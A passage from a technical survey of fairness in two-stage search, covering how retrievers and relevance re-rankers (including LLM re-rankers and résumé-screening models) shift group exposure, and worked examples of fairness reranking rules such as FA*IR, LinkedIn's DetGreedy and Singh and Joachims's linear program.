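The new predictor was significantly better than all the alternatives on the first five attributes. Its advantage was largest where exposure was very unequal. It also had the lowest error on six of seven attributes for SPLADE, a neural retriever that still matches individual words. Expanding the query with words from the top results usually made its predictions slightly worse. In one combination with SPLADE, at least one alternative beat it on three of the seven attributes.

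But the absolute errors are large for geography, the attribute closest to a demographic one. Jänich suggests requiring an error below 0.2, as an example, before using a predictor, and neither geographic result meets that threshold. With two groups and base-2 logarithms, an error of 0.25 is like predicting a 50% share for a group whose actual share is 22%.

The predictor also needs group labels for the whole collection. After retrieval, one can calculate the ceiling by counting the documents in the pool, so a prediction is useful mainly when a system has to choose a retriever or pool size in advance.

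### Items that appear in too many pools

A pool can also skew exposure without capping how much a group can get. If a re-ranker shuffles a pool at random, each group's expected share of the exposure equals its share of the pool. A group with 15 documents in a pool of 500 could fill the top ten, but after shuffling it would get only 3% of the exposure on average.

The effect can build up over many users. In *Random Isn't Always Fair* (2022), Bower, Lum and colleagues at Twitter showed that shuffling can make total exposure less equal than ranking by relevance does. In their example, ten users each have a pool of four producers, drawn from ten labelled A to J, and look only at the first result. In order of relevance, the first user's pool is A, B, C, J; the second's is B, C, D, J; and so on up to the tenth's, which is J, A, B, C.

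Each producer is the most relevant for exactly one user, so ranking by relevance gives each producer one impression. But J is in all ten pools, while A, B and C are in four each and D to I are in three each. Shuffling a pool gives every candidate in it a one-in-four chance of coming first. J's expected impressions therefore rise to 2.5, while those of A, B and C stay at 1 each and those of D to I drop to 0.75 each.

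Something similar can happen in real systems when the first stage finds too few candidates for a user and fills the pool with popular items. These items then appear in many pools even though they are not especially relevant to most of the users. Ranking by relevance keeps them low, but shuffling gives them the same chance of a high position as any other candidate.

Bower and colleagues' correction gives more weight to items that appear in few pools. It draws each ranking by lottery. An item's chance of first place is proportional to its weight, and the system repeats the draw with the remaining items for second place, third place and so on. The weight of item $j$ is

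$$w_j = \alpha e^{\beta s_j} + \frac{1}{W_j + \alpha},$$

where $s_j$ is its relevance score and $W_j$ is the number of pools that contain it. The researchers set $\beta$ in proportion to $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is large, the lottery nearly always follows the relevance order. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, the weight is close to $1/W_j$ and relevance hardly matters.

In the example above, weights of $1/W_j$ give J 1/10, A to C 1/4 each, and the others 1/3 each. In the first user's pool, J's chance of coming first is 0.1/0.85, or 12%, instead of 25%. Over all ten users, J's expected impressions fall from 2.5 to 1.01, and every other producer has between 0.91 and 1.12 expected impressions.

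Bower and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, measuring what share of all views went to the most viewed 1% of items. In the first test, each of 2,000 simulated users viewed ten items from a pool of 40, out of 1,000 items in total. Shuffling gave the top 1% more than 20% of the views. A lottery based only on relevance lowered this to 6% at best, and the corrected lottery lowered it to 2%.

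The second test used a German dataset of loan applicants, with 200 candidates, pools of 15 and five views per user. The corrected lottery brought the top share below 3% with the same quality of results as the other methods, which could not get below 12%. When the researchers allowed a top share above 16%, all the methods performed about equally well.

These results show that a second stage can offset some imbalance between pools if it is given how often each item appears in them. However, both tests favoured the method, because the ten items that appeared in the most pools also had low relevance. If the most frequent candidates were also the most relevant, reducing their exposure would harm the results more. The tests also measured inequality between individual items. Bower and colleagues describe a version for demographic groups, which replaces $W_j$ with the number of times the item's group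 appears in the pools, but did not test it.

Even with the correction, an item in only one pool can get at most one impression if each user asks for one ranking. The researchers acknowledge that severe imbalance may require changing the pools themselves, and that a live system would have to estimate the frequencies from earlier searches, which may no longer match current ones.

### Fair components in an unfair system

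Finding that both stages are fair when tested separately is not enough to approve the system. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition* that fair components do not always make a fair system. Their main definition is individual fairness, which limits how much two people's chances of an outcome may differ, with a tighter limit the more similar the people are for the task in question.

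One of their proofs concerns two advertisers competing for a single slot. Suppose an employer bids to show a job advert to each of two equally qualified people 50% of the time. A seller of household goods bids for one of them 80% of the time and for the other 20% of the time, because the first is more likely to buy. Each advertiser is fair by the standard of its own task. But if the seller wins whenever both bid, the person the seller bids for more often sees the job advert only 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5), while the other sees it 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5).

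Group averages can mislead in the same way. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, everyone in group B has a 0.75 chance of passing a test, while half of group A has a chance of 0.5 and the other half is certain to pass. Both groups average 0.75. If people take the test twice and need to pass only once, the averages become 0.9375 for B and 0.875 for A.

In a two-stage search, a document must enter the candidate pool and then reach the top results. If its chance of passing is the same at each stage and the stages are independent, the average chance of passing both is 0.75², or 0.5625, for group B. For group A, it is the average of 0.5² and 1², or 0.625. Group A has the advantage, even though an audit of either stage alone, covering all the documents, would show equal averages.

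The outcome of the second stage can also depend on who else gets through the first. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies systems that select a group of people and then score them within that group. It shows that unfairness can be arbitrarily large with only two stages. In its simplest example, a company divides everyone into teams and picks one team at random. Every member scores 1 if it is one particular team and 0 otherwise. Everyone has the same chance of selection, and the company treats all members of the chosen team alike. But two equally qualified people on different teams can get opposite scores if picked.

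In a more realistic example, Alice and Frank are up for promotion, and both have a qualification score of 0.8. Alice's team includes another person with 0.8 and one with 0.7, while Frank's closest rival has 0.6. Under a rule that promotes one person per team on average, Alice has a 35% chance and Frank has 57%. A well-meaning company can cause the same problem if it puts its most talented minority employees on the same teams so that they can support one another, because they then compete for the same promotions.

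Documents also compete with the rest of their pool, even when the re-ranker scores each one separately. If the first stage retrieves a group's documents mainly for queries with many strong candidates, the group can have high recall and still get little exposure. Dwork and colleagues propose designing the first stage so that similar individuals face similar competition. They prove that this keeps the whole system fair for a wide range of second-stage scoring rules, so the designers don't have to choose the rule in advance.

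Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019) reported more encouraging results in *Practical Compositional Fairness*, from experiments on a large production recommender that multiplied three scores, one for the chance of a click and two for user satisfaction. They compared pairs of items from different groups, in which users had clicked only one, and measured how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. The rate was 74% when the clicked item came from one group and 59% when it came from the other, a gap of about 15.5 percentage points.

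The researchers first simulated making each score fair by adjusting its distribution across the groups. Fixing one score left a gap of 0.07 to 0.13, and fixing all three reduced it to about 0.02. They then retrained the models with a fairness penalty, which left a gap of 0.067 to 0.088 when applied to one model and 0.013 when applied to all three.

This worked partly because the three scores were correlated. In a simulation where two scores were negatively correlated within one group, fixing both reduced the exposure gap only from 0.54 to 0.25. When the scores were independent, the same fix almost eliminated the gap. The result may not carry over to a retriever and a re-ranker, because the production system combined scores for the same items, whereas a first-stage cutoff removes documents. Wang and colleagues warn that if two components have opposite biases, correcting only one can make the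 final ranking less fair. The final list therefore has to be measured again after a change to either stage.

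## What re-rankers trained only for relevance do

Three studies have measured how relevance re-ranking affects the exposure of different groups, and their conclusions differ. On web passages, BERT models nearly doubled one measure of male bias. On Wikipedia articles, language models gave women and men almost equal exposure in long lists, but some strongly favored one gender when comparing two articles at a time. A 2026 comparison of six re-rankers found that fairness hardly changed. All three results could be correct because the measures are so different, and the 2026 figures contain signs of a change that the main score did not capture.

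### Web passages

Rekabsaz and Schedl took 1,765 questions that mention no gender, such as "what is the meaning of resurrect", from Bing's logs and ran them against the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. They compared BM25's ranking with those of six neural models that re-ranked its results, including two BERT cross-encoders that reordered the top 200.

All the systems leaned male, and the BERT models leaned further than BM25. These are the Rank Bias scores for four of the re-rankers, in the version that adds up word counts and in the version that only checks whether a passage contains a gendered word:

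| | Word counts, top 5 | Word counts, top 30 | Any gendered word, top 5 | Any gendered word, top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.030 | 0.041 |
| PACRR | 0.102 | 0.083 | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| ConvKNRM | 0.076 | 0.082 | 0.039 | 0.049 |
| BERT-Base | 0.106 | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| BERT-Large | 0.101 | 0.083 | 0.057 | 0.052 |

The second version is easier to interpret. In BM25's top five, the share of passages with a male word was 3 percentage points higher than the share with a female word, and BERT-Base widened the gap to 5.9 points. The increase amounts to roughly one extra male-leaning passage for every seven queries. The effect is small for any one search, but it appeared in nearly all of the 96 comparisons between a neural model and BM25.

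Better relevance did not fully explain the bias. BERT-Large was slightly more accurate than BERT-Base and slightly less biased. ConvKNRM was more accurate than PACRR, yet its word-count score for the top five was almost the same as BM25's. The four older models also tended to lean further towards men when they started from word embeddings trained on other text instead of random numbers, so they probably learned part of the bias before training on any ranking data.

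BM25's scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the change came from the pool. In the second version, its score rises from 0.030 in the top five to 0.041 in the top 20 and stays there in the top 30. If ranks 31 to 200 have a similar mix, a random order of the pool would score about 0.041. A little over a third of BERT-Base's increase would then come from discarding BM25's order, and the rest from how the model itself ranks documents.

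The choice of questions may have exaggerated the difference. For each of the seven systems, Rekabsaz and Schedl collected the 500 questions with the most male-leaning results and the 500 with the most female-leaning ones, then kept those that human annotators judged gender-neutral. Twelve of these 14 lists came from re-rankers. A question selected because a re-ranker's results were extreme will usually have less extreme results under BM25. The scores also don't measure how large the effect is on ordinary questions.

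### Wikipedia articles in lists and in pairs

*Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and Llama 2 13B as listwise re-rankers, with MonoT5 and MonoBERT for comparison. The tests used 44 queries from the 2022 TREC track and 57 from the 2021 track. Each query came with 200 articles, some relevant and some taken from other queries. The first four models received only the article titles, while MonoT5 and MonoBERT received the full text.

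The researchers divided the average exposure of articles about women by that of articles about men, so 1 means equal exposure. The six models scored between 0.96 and 1.03. The ratios comparing articles about places or people outside Europe with articles about European ones ranged from 0.93 to 1.04 over the two years.

These ratios are close to 1, or equal exposure, partly because the lists are long, which limits how far a ratio can move from 1. If 200 articles are split evenly between two groups and every article from one group ranks below every article from the other, the ratio is still 0.66 with the usual logarithmic weights. A score of 0.93 is therefore about a fifth of the way from equality to complete separation. The language models were also poor at the task. GPT-4 put only two or three relevant articles in its top 20, and a model that orders articles almost at random will give two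 groups similar exposure whatever its biases are.

In a second test, the models had to choose the more relevant of two articles, one from each group. Both articles were relevant or both were irrelevant, and the researchers asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped. The table gives the number of wins for women's articles divided by the number for men's, next to the exposure ratio from the lists:

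| | Exposure ratio in lists | Both relevant | Both irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.66 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.03 | 1.87 | 3.16 |

Mistral-7B's ranked lists look fair, but when the man's and the woman's articles were both relevant, it picked the man's more than twice as often. Llama 2 favoured the woman's. For region, which article the models favoured also depended on relevance. In the 2022 data, three of the four models favoured the non-European article when both were relevant, but three of the four favoured the European one when neither was.

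Position mattered at least as much as gender in these pairs. When both articles were relevant, GPT-4 chose the woman's article 25% of the time and the man's 23%. In the remaining half or so, its answer presumably changed when the articles swapped places.

The prompt's wording had the largest effect. The prompt described the searchers as WikiProject coordinators. When Wang and colleagues added the word "female" to that description, MonoT5's exposure ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.94 and GPT-4's from 1.00 to 1.26. The models ranked as if "female" described the articles wanted rather than the people searching.

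The paper does not give the exposure ratio of the lists before re-ranking, so it shows which preferences the models had but not whether they increased or reduced an existing disparity.

### Six re-rankers and one stable score

Samuel and colleagues did score the lists before and after. They gave six re-rankers the top 500 articles from each of four first-stage rankings: BM25 with the keyword queries, BM25 with the rewritten queries, a dense retriever (Qwen3-Embedding-8B), and a fusion of the last two. These are the results for the top ten with the rewritten queries:

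| | nDCG, BM25 | AWRF, BM25 | AWRF, dense | nDCG, fusion | AWRF, fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.540 | 0.336 | 0.347 | 0.416 | 0.344 |
| RankZephyr | 0.760 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.765 | 0.336 |
| ReasonRank | 0.712 | 0.338 | 0.341 | 0.747 | 0.339 |
| RankLLaMA | 0.526 | 0.337 | 0.340 | 0.588 | 0.337 |
| MonoT5 | 0.721 | 0.343 | 0.341 | 0.713 | 0.342 |
| Qwen3-Reranker | 0.617 | 0.337 | 0.342 | 0.605 | 0.343 |
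| Rank1 | 0.721 | 0.344 | 0.336 | 0.763 | 0.343 |

Re-ranking sharply improved relevance in most cases but changed the fairness metric AWRF by at most 0.011. Every re-ranked list passed the equivalence test against its first-stage ranking. Reasoning made no consistent difference. The researchers conclude that current re-rankers "preserve the fairness characteristics of their input ranking".

The three first-stage rankings scored 0.336, 0.347 and 0.344. All six re-rankers raised the lowest score and lowered the other two, bringing the average over the six models to about 0.340 in all three cases. These differences are small enough to be chance. If the pattern is real, the re-rankers replaced each first-stage mix with one of their own instead of preserving it, and the new mixes happened to score about the same.

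### Why the overall score barely moves

The equivalence margin of 0.05 is wider than the range of average scores, so it matters whether AWRF could have changed that much when the ten articles are spread over more than 11 million narrow groups.

One can rewrite the AWRF formula as

$$\text{AWRF} = \tfrac12\sum_g\left[e_g\log_2\left(1+\frac{t_g}{e_g}\right)+t_g\log_2\left(1+\frac{e_g}{t_g}\right)\right],$$

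where the sum covers only groups that have both some exposure $e_g$ and a target $t_g$ above zero. All other groups contribute nothing. A top-ten list therefore gets its whole score from the few narrow groups its articles belong to.

Suppose each of the ten articles is in a different narrow group, and each group has a target of 1.7%. AWRF is then 0.34, about the level in the study, and it stays the same in any order because the ten targets are equal. If three of the articles are about women, moving them from the bottom three places to the top three raises women's exposure from 18% to 50% but doesn't change overall AWRF. Replacing them with three articles about men doesn't change it either, as long as the new articles belong to three other narrow groups with the same target.

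The score changes if the new articles come from groups with different targets. In the example, replacing the top article with one from a group whose target is practically zero lowers AWRF by 0.042. A re-ranker could do this on every query and still stay within the 0.05 margin.

AWRF can vary more when the ranked lists are longer. The 27 submissions to the TREC track ranked 500 articles per query, and their AWRF ranged from 0.442 to 0.525, a spread four times as wide as the one in Samuel and colleagues' study. Some of those systems were designed for fairness, so the two spreads are not strictly comparable.

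The same ranking can also get a different AWRF depending on how many attributes are included. Ekstrand and colleagues also published the combined score $M_1$ for single attributes and smaller sets of them. Dividing the winning submission's $M_1$ by its nDCG gives an approximate AWRF of 0.94 for gender, 0.74 for a set of demographic attributes and 0.50 for all eight attributes.

### Gender and region on their own

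Samuel and colleagues published single-attribute scores only for the oracle ranking. They built this list from the relevance labels, so its top ten had an nDCG of 0.886 before re-ranking. The paper reports $M_1$ for each attribute and treats it as nearly the same as AWRF because nDCG is close to 1. This approximation works for the output of the best re-rankers but not for the input list. When Rank1 re-ranks the list, gender $M_1$ rises from 0.868 to 0.936, but nDCG also rises from 0.886 to 0.996, so the increase in $M_1$ doesn't by itself show that fairness improved.

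Dividing each $M_1$ by the matching nDCG removes most of this effect. The results are approximations, since an average of products is not the product of the averages:

| | nDCG | Gender | First letter of the title | Region of the sources | Region of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle input | 0.886 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| RankLLaMA | 0.825 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-Reranker | 0.923 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
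| Rank1 | 0.996 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| RankZephyr | 0.972 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| ReasonRank | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| MonoT5 | 1.000 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

Gender fairness appears to fall from 0.98 to 0.94 with Rank1 and to 0.90 with MonoT5. Overall AWRF on the same lists fell from 0.352 to 0.348 with Rank1 and to 0.345 with MonoT5.

The drop is probably real rather than a product of the approximation. The figures for MonoT5 and ReasonRank are reliable because their nDCG is 1.000, so only the input's figure is in doubt. The input's nDCG exceeds its gender $M_1$ by 0.018, which is the average fairness shortfall with each query weighted by its nDCG. For the input's true gender score to be as low as Rank1's 0.94, the shortfall would have to come from queries where the input's nDCG was about 0.3. To match MonoT5's 0.90, that nDCG would have to be about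 0.2. Values this low are very unlikely because the input is an oracle list made from the labels. We can't tell whether the drop is statistically significant without the scores for each query.

If two groups each have a target of 50% of the exposure, an AWRF of 0.98 means that the less exposed group gets about 34%. At 0.94 it gets about 23%, and at 0.90 about 16%. The actual gender score also counts "unknown" as a group, so the drop does not prove that women lost exposure to men. The paper doesn't report the exposure shares, which would settle this.

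The re-rankers whose fairness dropped most filled the top ten almost entirely with relevant articles. RankLLaMA, which made the oracle list less relevant, kept gender fairness at 0.98. This may be because the oracle list is close to a random sample of the relevant articles, so it roughly reproduces their mix of groups. A good re-ranker instead picks the articles whose text fits the query best, and these can come disproportionately from one group even when all the candidates are relevant.

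### Whether the pool explains the result

Samuel and colleagues give three reasons why all six re-rankers scored alike. Nobody trained the models to be fair, the text often doesn't mention demographic attributes such as geography, and a re-ranker cannot add diversity that the pool lacks.

The third reason is true in general but doesn't explain the oracle condition. The pool in that condition had 500 articles, most of them relevant, including the ten initially ranked at the top. Any re-ranker could have matched the input's gender score of about 0.98 by leaving those ten in place. A fixed pool can explain why a re-ranker fails to improve on the first stage, but it can't explain why the re-ranker makes the list less fair.

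The researchers' second reason, which links the low scores for region to missing information in the text, has a similar problem. The oracle list, which they made from labels without using the text, already scored only about 0.86 for the region of the subject. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the target. Half of the target follows the world's population, but the articles that Wikipedia's editors tagged as relevant do not. Ten articles also cannot cover 21 regional groups in the right proportions. The re-rankers then lowered the score by another 0.02 to 0.04 in the four cases where nDCG came close to 1.

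For MonoT5 and Rank1, the drop was largest for gender, which pronouns and first names make obvious in most biographies. This is consistent with the idea that re-rankers shift exposure most for attributes they can detect.

The first reason, training only for relevance, is the only one left. It explains why the models do nothing specifically to balance groups, but it doesn't imply that the balance will stay the same after re-ranking.

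### When a relevance score amplifies a disparity

The studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| | Rekabsaz and Schedl | Wang and colleagues | Samuel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Male and female words in a passage | Women and men, or Europe and elsewhere | Eight attributes crossed |
| Candidates per query | 200 for BERT | 200 | 500 |
| Part of the list scored | Top 5 to top 30 | Whole list, and pairs | Top 10 |
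| Score for the input order | Yes | No | Yes |
| Finding | More male bias | Near equality in lists, preferences in pairs | No important change |

Whether a relevance re-ranker amplifies a disparity depends on how its scores relate to group membership within the pool. If they are unrelated, the top of the re-ranked list will on average have the same mix as the pool, which may differ from the mix at the top of the first-stage ranking. BM25's top ten for the sailing query was mostly American, and if the 500 candidates below it were less so, even a re-ranker with no regional preference would have made the top ten more diverse.

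If one group tends to get lower scores, choosing a short list from a deep pool magnifies the difference in representation. Suppose a pool of 500 is half from each group, and both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but one group's average is 0.3 standard deviations lower. That group would fill about 44% of the places in the top 250, but only 32% in the top ten. The top ten comes from the extreme end of the two curves, where a small difference in averages has the largest effect on each group's share.

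By this reasoning, the choice of measure is a likelier explanation than pool depth for why Samuel and colleagues found stability where Rekabsaz and Schedl found amplification. The two studies scored similar shares of their pools, the top 2% for Samuel and colleagues and the top 2.5% for Rekabsaz and Schedl. Rank Bias compares two groups directly, whereas the overall AWRF can stay the same while women's exposure nearly triples. Wang and colleagues' exposure ratio covers all 200 places, so a preference that decides the first few results has little effect on it. Both Wikipedia studies tested MonoT5. In one, it gave women and men nearly equal exposure over 200 articles, and in the other, its gender score for the top ten fell by about 0.08.

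The kind of document may also matter. A web passage that answers a general question can be about a man or a woman, and a model may have learned to treat one version as more typical. For a WikiProject query, the gender of an article's subject is often related to the topic.

Listwise models can also inherit a disparity through the order of the first-stage results. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*, placed the relevant passage at each position from 1 to 20 in the input. The existing re-rankers they tested did worse when it came late in the list. The researchers suggest this happens because language models attend more to the beginning of a text and because the relevant passages in the training data were mostly near the top. When a model omits passages from its answer, systems also commonly add them at the end in first-stage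 order.

These models read a long list in overlapping windows, starting from the bottom. With the usual window of 20 passages and a step of 10, a passage at position 500 must rank in the upper half of 48 consecutive windows before it can be considered for the top ten. Even a slight disadvantage for late positions adds up over that many windows, and it affects any group that the first stage ranked low.

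When Qiao and colleagues shuffled the input, RankZephyr's average nDCG over ten test collections fell modestly, from 0.511 to 0.498. They did not look at demographic groups. In Samuel and colleagues' results, the two listwise models' AWRF was no closer to the first-stage AWRF than the pointwise models' was, but AWRF would probably not have shown the difference anyway.

This suggests that comparing two overall scores is less informative than comparing three figures for each group: its share of exposure in the first-stage top ten, its share of the pool, and its share of exposure after re-ranking. If re-ranking moves a group's share of exposure towards its share of the pool, this may only mean that the first-stage order no longer counts. If it moves past that share, the re-ranker's scores favour or disfavour the group, though a real difference in relevance may be part of the reason, which the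 labels can help to check.

### Résumé search

Recruiters' search tools also retrieve candidates and then re-rank them. Most tests of language models on résumés change the candidate's apparent gender or ethnicity but keep the qualifications the same, so any difference in rank comes from that change.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each, covering four ethnicities and two genders. The versions had no names and differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. Eighteen language models scored each résumé from 1 to 100, as a pointwise re-ranker would, and also compared each version with a copy without these details. The models tended to favour versions that suggested Chinese or Caucasian men. Asking for a short explanation before the verdict did not reliably reduce the disparity, and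 increased it for some models.

The models could also identify the groups, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1) of at least 0.93 for ethnicity and 0.91 for gender. Gemini 3 Flash's ethnicity score dropped from 0.97 to 0.13 when the language entries were removed. Removing names from the candidate pool therefore doesn't prevent a re-ranker from reacting to ethnicity. A job can require certain languages, but Tan and colleagues left out vacancies that did.

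Other audits found biases in different directions. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) reviews earlier work in which one GPT model gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones, while other models favoured White applicants over Hispanic ones. Another study it cites found that adding realistic details about the company produced a bias of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. In the paper's own experiment, five models estimated salaries for male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, and every model gave the male versions a higher average, by 1% to 3%. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025), which compared 12 model versions, reports both progress and persistent problems. The direction of a re-ranker's bias therefore has to be measured with the model, prompt and kind of job that the system uses.

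The largest recent comparison of complete systems comes from TalentCLEF, a shared task on job matching. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams ranked 476 synthetic résumés for each of 40 vacancies, in English and Spanish. The organisers then compared the rankings for masculine and feminine versions of the same résumés, which differed only in names, job titles and other gendered words. They measured the similarity of the rankings with rank-biased overlap, which gives more weight to the top and equals 1 when two rankings are identical.

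Overlap varied widely among the systems with a re-ranking stage. The system with the highest overlap, 0.990, was also the most accurate in the task. It combined several retrievers with language models that scored and re-ranked the candidates, and it first extracted skills and tasks from each résumé, which may have reduced the influence of names and gendered titles. The lowest score, 0.696, also belonged to a system with a re-ranker and was below the organisers' simple baseline of 0.785. Three systems without re-ranking scored between 0.821 and 0.952. Having a re-ranker therefore doesn't determine how stable a ranking is. Gasco and colleagues did not score the stages separately, and the overlap doesn't show which gender gained.

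A single stability or fairness score can miss problems here too. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) describes an example audit with five vacancies and 100 candidates. Changes in score and in who stayed in the top results were within tolerance for all ten demographic variations, but the average change in rank and the nDCG were both borderline. One borderline result involved the neutral baseline, so an audit also needs to measure how much the ranking varies when nothing demographic has changed.

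The language of the documents can determine whether first-stage retrieval produces a gender disparity for the re-ranker to inherit. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, tested 11 embedding models, the kind used for dense first-stage retrieval, on freelancer profiles in five languages. When they switched a profile between masculine and feminine wording, its rank changed by less than half a place on average in English. In French, where job titles and adjectives carry gender, the average change ranged from 106 to 525 places out of about 4,000, depending on the model. The model with the largest shift almost always favoured the masculine version. The model that was most accurate on project descriptions moved French profiles by 114 places on average but showed almost no preference for either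 gender.

Jouanneau and colleagues consider most of these shifts unimportant in practice because they happen far below the results a recruiter looks at. That is reasonable when the embedding model produces the final list. But in a two-stage system with a pool of a few hundred, a shift of 100 places or more can decide whether a candidate reaches the re-ranker. An audit that scores only the top ten of the first stage, or that tests the system only in English, would miss this.

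## Reordering the candidates under a fairness rule

A fairness rule takes the re-ranker's scores, a group label for each candidate and a target share for each group, and reorders the candidates to bring the groups closer to their targets. It needs no retraining, but it can't add candidates from outside the pool. The three rules described here use the same inputs but can produce quite different lists.

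Suppose a re-ranker has scored ten job candidates, six men and four women:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | W1 | M6 | W2 | W3 | W4 |
| Score | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The women make up 40% of the pool but get only 28% of the exposure, because the highest-ranked woman is sixth. From here on, the target for women is 40%.

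### FA\*IR: a minimum that allows for chance

Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, treat a list as unfair if it has fewer members of a protected group than chance would explain. Imagine filling each place by tossing a biased coin that picks the protected group with probability $p$. If $c$ of the top $i$ candidates belong to that group, the chance of getting $c$ or fewer in this way is

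$$F(c;i,p)=\sum_{x=0}^{c}\binom{i}{x}p^x(1-p)^{i-x}.$$

The list fails if this chance is $\alpha$ or less at any depth $i$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the value in the paper's experiments, the protected group must have its first, second and third members by these places:

| Target share | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | after 12 | after 12 |
| 30% | 7 | 12 | after 12 |
| 40% | 5 | 9 | 12 |
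| 50% | 4 | 7 | 9 |

These minimums are lenient. With a 20% target, a top ten passes even if it includes nobody from the group. With a 50% target, it passes even if the group holds only places 4, 7 and 9, which give it just 23% of the exposure.

Testing at every depth also gives a fair list many chances to fail. With a 50% target, a list made by fair coin tosses fails somewhere in the top ten 13% of the time instead of 10%. Zehlike and colleagues therefore use a smaller $\alpha$ for the individual tests, which lowers the minimums further and brings the overall rate back to 10%. With a 50% target, this $\alpha$ is 0.0207 for a list of 100 and 0.0096 for a list of 1,000. For some short lists, no $\alpha$ gives a rate of 10%, because the minimums can only change by whole candidates.

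The algorithm has three steps:

1. Split the pool into protected and other candidates, and sort each part by score.
2. Calculate the minimum number of protected candidates at every depth.
3. Go down the list. If the next place requires another protected candidate, take the best one left. Otherwise, take the best candidate left from either part.

In the ten-candidate pool, with $\alpha=0.1$ and no correction, the first four places go to men and the rule requires a woman in the fifth. W1 moves up one place, past M5, and nothing else changes.

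Zehlike and colleagues prove that no other list does better than FA\*IR's if it meets the same minimums and keeps each group in score order. They judge a list by its worst-treated candidate, the one whose score most exceeds that of someone ranked above them. They look first at the candidates left off the list and then at those on it. FA\*IR handles only one protected group at a time.

### The LinkedIn algorithms

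Geyik and colleagues handle any number of groups and make no allowance for chance. At every depth $k$, a group with target share $p$ should have at least $\lfloor pk \rfloor$ members ($pk$ rounded down) and at most $\lceil pk \rceil$ ($pk$ rounded up). Their greedy algorithm, DetGreedy, fills one place at a time. If any groups are about to fall below their minimum, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it takes the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups still below their maximum.

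| Place | Minimum women | Minimum men | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | M1 (best score) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | M2 (best score) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | W1 (women below minimum) |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | M3 (best score) |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | W2 (women below minimum) |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | M4 (best score) |
| 7 | 2 | 4 | M5 (best score) |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | W3 (women below minimum) |
| 9 | 3 | 5 | M6 (best score) |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | W4 (women below minimum) |

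The women now hold places 3, 5, 8 and 10, and their exposure rises from 28% to 33%. That is still below 40%, even though the list meets the rule at every depth. The minimum rounds down, and in this pool a woman gets a place only when the minimum requires it.

With four or more groups, DetGreedy can reach a place in the ranking where it cannot meet every group's minimum. Suppose the targets are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, and each of the two small groups has one of the two best candidates. DetGreedy gives those candidates the first two places. Both large groups then need their first member by the third place, but only one of them can have it. Geyik and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with three groups or fewer.

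Two variants, DetCons and DetRelaxed, look ahead and favour the group whose next minimum comes soonest. The researchers found no failures with either, but could not prove that there are none. They do have a proof for DetConstSort, which works differently:

1. Increase the depth $k$ until some group's minimum goes up.
2. Add that group's best remaining candidate to the end of the list, and record $k$ as the lowest place this candidate may occupy.
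3. Move the new candidate up past anyone with a lower score, as long as nobody drops below their own lowest permitted place.

In the ten-candidate pool, DetConstSort gives the same order as DetGreedy.

### Exposure as a linear program

Singh and Joachims's 2018 method controls exposure directly. Instead of one ranking, it chooses the probability $P_{ij}$ that candidate $i$ appears in place $j$. With scores $u_i$ and position weights $v_j$, and two groups $A$ and $B$, one version of the problem is

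$$\max_P \sum_{i,j} u_i P_{ij} v_j \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i P_{ij}=1,\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=1,\quad P_{ij}\ge 0,$$

$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\sum_j P_{ij}v_j=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\sum_j P_{ij}v_j.$$

The first line maximizes the relevance of the results while matching candidates to places one to one. The second line requires average exposure per member to be the same for every group. Every condition is linear, so a standard solver can find the best $P$. A further step splits $P$ into ordinary rankings, each with a probability, and the system draws one for each search.

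For the ten candidates, one optimal solution uses two rankings, each in about half of the searches. The first is M1, W1, M2, M3, W2, M4, M5, W3, W4, M6. The second is the same except that W1 comes before M1. Women get 36% of the exposure in the first and 44% in the second, for an average of 40%. Singh and Joachims also have a version that makes exposure proportional to relevance. Women have 37% of the total score in this pool, so that version would give them 37% of the exposure.

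The same 40% target therefore has quite different effects under the three rules:

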